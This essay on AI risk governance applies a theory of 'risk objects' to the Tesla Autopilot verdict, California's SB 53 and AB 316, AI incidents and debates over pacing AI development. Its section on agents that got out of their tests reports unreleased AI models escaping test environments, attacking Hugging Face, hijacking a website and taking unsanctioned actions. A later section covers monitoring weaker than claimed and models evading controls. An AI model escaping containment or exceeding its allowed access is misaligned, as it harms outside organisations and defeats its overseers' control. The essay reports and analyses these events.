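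Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged that developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, had the most responsibility for addressing the risks, and that users and the general public were the most vulnerable.

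Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of being able to act, being obliged to act and allowing the harm by failing to act. Hilgartner would want to keep at least the first two apart. Saeri and colleagues also listed "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate risks, though they acknowledged that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong to both. The first description starts from the model and the second from the person using it. The experts they surveyed put both among the five most severe risks, so they could worry about the harm without choosing between the two risk objects.

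The main weakness of an entity-based rule is that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A small company can adapt an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and a rule for large companies would not cover it. DeepSeek's example also suggests that a developer can get close to the leaders while spending much less on training. Covering more companies would reduce this problem but would also bring back the burden on small firms that the proposal was meant to avoid.

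California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines the two approaches. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the European figure. They must publish certain information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

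A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train the same model as a company with $600 million, and the state would not require such a plan from it. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, would have to notify the European Commission. But if that was its largest model, it would have no obligations under California's SB 53, however large its revenue.

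## Who is blamed and who gains control when the AI risk is redefined?

Hilgartner's claim that redefining a risk can "redistribute responsibility" for it is easiest to check in court, where a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the blame. A Miami jury did this in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about the driver-assistance system Autopilot. Three disputes from 2026 are much further from a conclusion. They concern AI agents that got out of their tests, one developer's safety claims, and the pace of AI development.

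### A dropped phone and a $243 million verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, where Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

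Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault (Insurance Journal, 2025). Car makers had said much the same about drivers in the 1950s, but Tesla had better grounds than most because McGee admitted he had been distracted. Blaming the driver had also worked before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. In *Benavides*, the victim was for the first time a third party, and someone standing at the roadside is harder to blame for their own injuries than a driver is.

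The jury accepted both risk objects. It found that Tesla had sold a defective product and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash, but it assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Exlitem. It put the compensation due for the crash at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

Tesla's share of compensation ≈ 0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

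Tesla's total = $43 million + $200 million = $243 million

McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs, Fortune (2025) reported.

The two sides also disagree about the total. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla counts only its own $43 million, which would cut the punitive award to $129 million and the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would raise the limit to $387 million and leave the award unchanged. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of blame the jury gave McGee reduces both the compensatory damages Tesla owes and the limit on punitive damages.

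The two kinds of damages also rest on different risk objects. The plaintiffs sued under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains in a brief supporting Tesla's appeal, strict liability depends on the condition of the product, while punitive damages punish the defendant's behaviour. The risk object is therefore the car for the $43 million in compensatory damages and the company for the $200 million in punitive damages, a shift similar to the one in Nader's list from "built-in oversteer" to "irresponsible corporate officials". Over four-fifths of the damages against Tesla punish the company's conduct, although the jury mostly blamed the driver.

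The foundation argues that Tesla deserves no punishment because Autopilot met industry standards, Tesla kept improving its warnings and safety features, and someone else bore most of the fault. With the first two points, the foundation tries to displace the risk object by showing that the controls were adequate. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the case, had already refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* page lists the appeal as pending, so the final division of responsibility is still unknown.

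The verdict ordered Tesla to pay damages but did not require it to change Autopilot. But in its brief, the Chamber asks the appeal court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", which suggests that business groups expect damages to work like a design rule. A Florida bill would also have taken part of the decision away from juries. Electrek reports that it would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March.

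A jury has to make the shares add up to a hundred and can divide them only among parties who could be made to pay, so the 67 and 33 per cent should not be read as a measurement of causes. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, re-examined the crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The operator spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and a built-in delay then held back any emergency action for a second. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one and had no safety management system. Macrae sorts such causes into five domains, from the technological to the cultural, without giving any of them a percentage.

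### When the defendant blames the AI

McGee was an obvious person to blame. With a more autonomous system there may be no driver, and a company might say the AI did it. California has barred this defence since 1 January 2026 under a law known as AB 316. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried this argument.

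AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI the way people blame the storm for a "natural" disaster, but it does not determine who should pay instead. Defendants may still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, they may also argue that others were at fault. If the furniture wholesaler sued in California over its stolen payroll details, neither the developer nor the software firm could argue that the assistant had acted on its own, but both could still blame the thief or the wholesaler's late security update.

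AB 316 keeps responsibility with people and companies but doesn't assign it to any one of them. It would have made no difference in *Benavides* even if the crash had happened in California, because Tesla blamed a person.

### Agents that got out of their tests

Uber was deliberately testing its car on public roads, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left a test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

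Lawyers and journalists often call these systems "rogue agents", which makes the model the risk object. The European Commission has instead directed its inquiries at the developers. Its AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

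The companies may have a good legal answer, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes an unnamed Commission official who said that the Act becomes enforceable if an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory, where the virus is dangerous but the laboratory has the duty to contain it.

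The Commission has not been consistent about when the Act applies. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that developers of advanced models have duties from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It told MLex that internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The unnamed official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase unless a model got out. If the duties begin with training, a developer can break the law through careless containment even if nothing escapes, but duties that begin only with an escape come too late to require anyone to prevent it.

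Scannell's reading seems right for a test that stays sealed. It is weaker once an agent reaches somebody else's computers, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But lawmakers presumably wrote that limit for tests that a company intends to run in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exemption was that broad.

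European liability law leaves a similar gap. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company should only have to say it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. The EU had also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gap with Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

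Treating the developer as the risk object is also difficult because developers are not the only ones who run tests. AISI, a British government institute, ran a fictional hacking exercise 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, some directed at real people and organisations, according to a report on Euronext's site. If the danger lies in poor containment, some of the responsibility belongs to AISI, because it set up the test, while the developers supplied the models.

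Some control has already moved to the AI Office, which can now demand information that companies previously chose whether to share. The Next Web reported that when the Hugging Face breach became public, Benifei complained that European officials had learned of it "from a corporate blog". By 7 September, OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on a German website that its agents had hijacked, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Blame has moved much less, since the Commission has not found either company in breach. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. A Californian court might settle who is responsible before the Commission does.

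### Low risk, weak controls

Anthropic maintained that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (pursuing aims the company did not intend). In Hilgartner's terms, this is a displacing move because Anthropic accepts that its models could be dangerous but denies that the danger is significant.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's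 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simplified calculation, which is not METR's, shows why the reason matters:

chance of harm = chance the model is able to cause it × chance it then tries × chance the controls then fail

Suppose one developer has a weak model and poor controls, and another has a strong model and excellent controls. With invented numbers, their risks could be identical:

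weak model, poor controls: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.00045

strong model, excellent controls: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00045

Both developers can truthfully report a risk of about 1 in 2,200. If the first developer's next model is as capable as the second's, and nothing else changes, the first developer's risk rises ninetyfold to about 1 in 25 (0.0405). Greater capability alone could never raise the second developer's risk above 1 in 2,000. In practice, a more capable model might also be better at evading the controls, which would raise both figures.

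A displacement that depends on a model's limited capability lasts only until the next big improvement, which the company relying on it is working to produce. Every section of a risk report can therefore be correct about today's models while the report gives almost no reassurance about next year's. Anthropic can fairly say that METR agreed with its conclusion for the models in question, but it cannot extend that conclusion to a stronger model without showing that its controls would work, which METR doubted.

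The review fits Hilgartner's account of emplacing well, since one of the moves he lists is challenging the adequacy of existing controls. But it is a poor test of the page 47 claim, because Anthropic was responsible for its models before the review and still is, and a nonprofit's opinion creates no legal duty. METR instead changed the argument that Anthropic would need to make next time.

### Who should set the pace?

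In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The company leaders were asking for something new, but a European Commission spokesperson claimed that the EU already had the authority to act, replying that it had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

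*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes possible legislation that would require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His risk object is largely the developer and its process for building models. The final decision on dangerous training would move from the company to the state.

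Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This makes the model's ability the risk object and leaves the limits to an agreement among developers. Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, then

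perplexity = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it as the measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at breaking into networks, for example, without making it better at predicting text. The objection is strong and resembles the one against compute thresholds. Still,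 Kaplan and OpenAI both treat capability as something to limit, so they disagree about how to measure it, not about where the danger lies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. This description makes the proposed law a risk object too, with fair regulation as the thing at risk. Sacks could be right about the law even if advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei says. His charge is best judged by the plan's likely effects. The plan would allow the government to stop Anthropic's own training, which counts against the charge, but outside tests and resident evaluators would probably burden a newcomer more than a company of Anthropic's size.

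A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised in November called Anthropic itself "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Like Nader's attack on the Corvair, the statement singles out one manufacturer. It is also compatible with much of Amodei's plan, because distrust of Anthropic strengthens the case for letting a government stop its training.

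None of this had changed anyone's legal duties by early December. The dispute also fits Hilgartner's theory badly. His account suggests that companies will emphasise whichever cause leaves the work to somebody else, but here developers were asking for duties of their own. A company that accepts an obligation may gain a say in the rules, which could reconcile these requests with the theory. But if both avoiding duties and requesting them count as confirming the theory, companies' behaviour is no longer evidence for it.

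| Dispute | Competing risk objects | What had moved by early December 2026 | Fit with the page 47 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for Autopilot | The driver, the car, Tesla | A third of the fault, subject to appeal; no duty to redesign | Good on blame, partial on duty |
| Tests that reached outside systems | The model, the developer's testing | Some control over information, to the Commission | Good on control, undecided on blame |
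| Anthropic's low-risk claim | The model, the safeguards | No formal responsibility or duty | Hardly a test |
| Pace of development | The model, developers in general, Anthropic, the proposed law | Nothing binding | Poor, since developers asked for duties |
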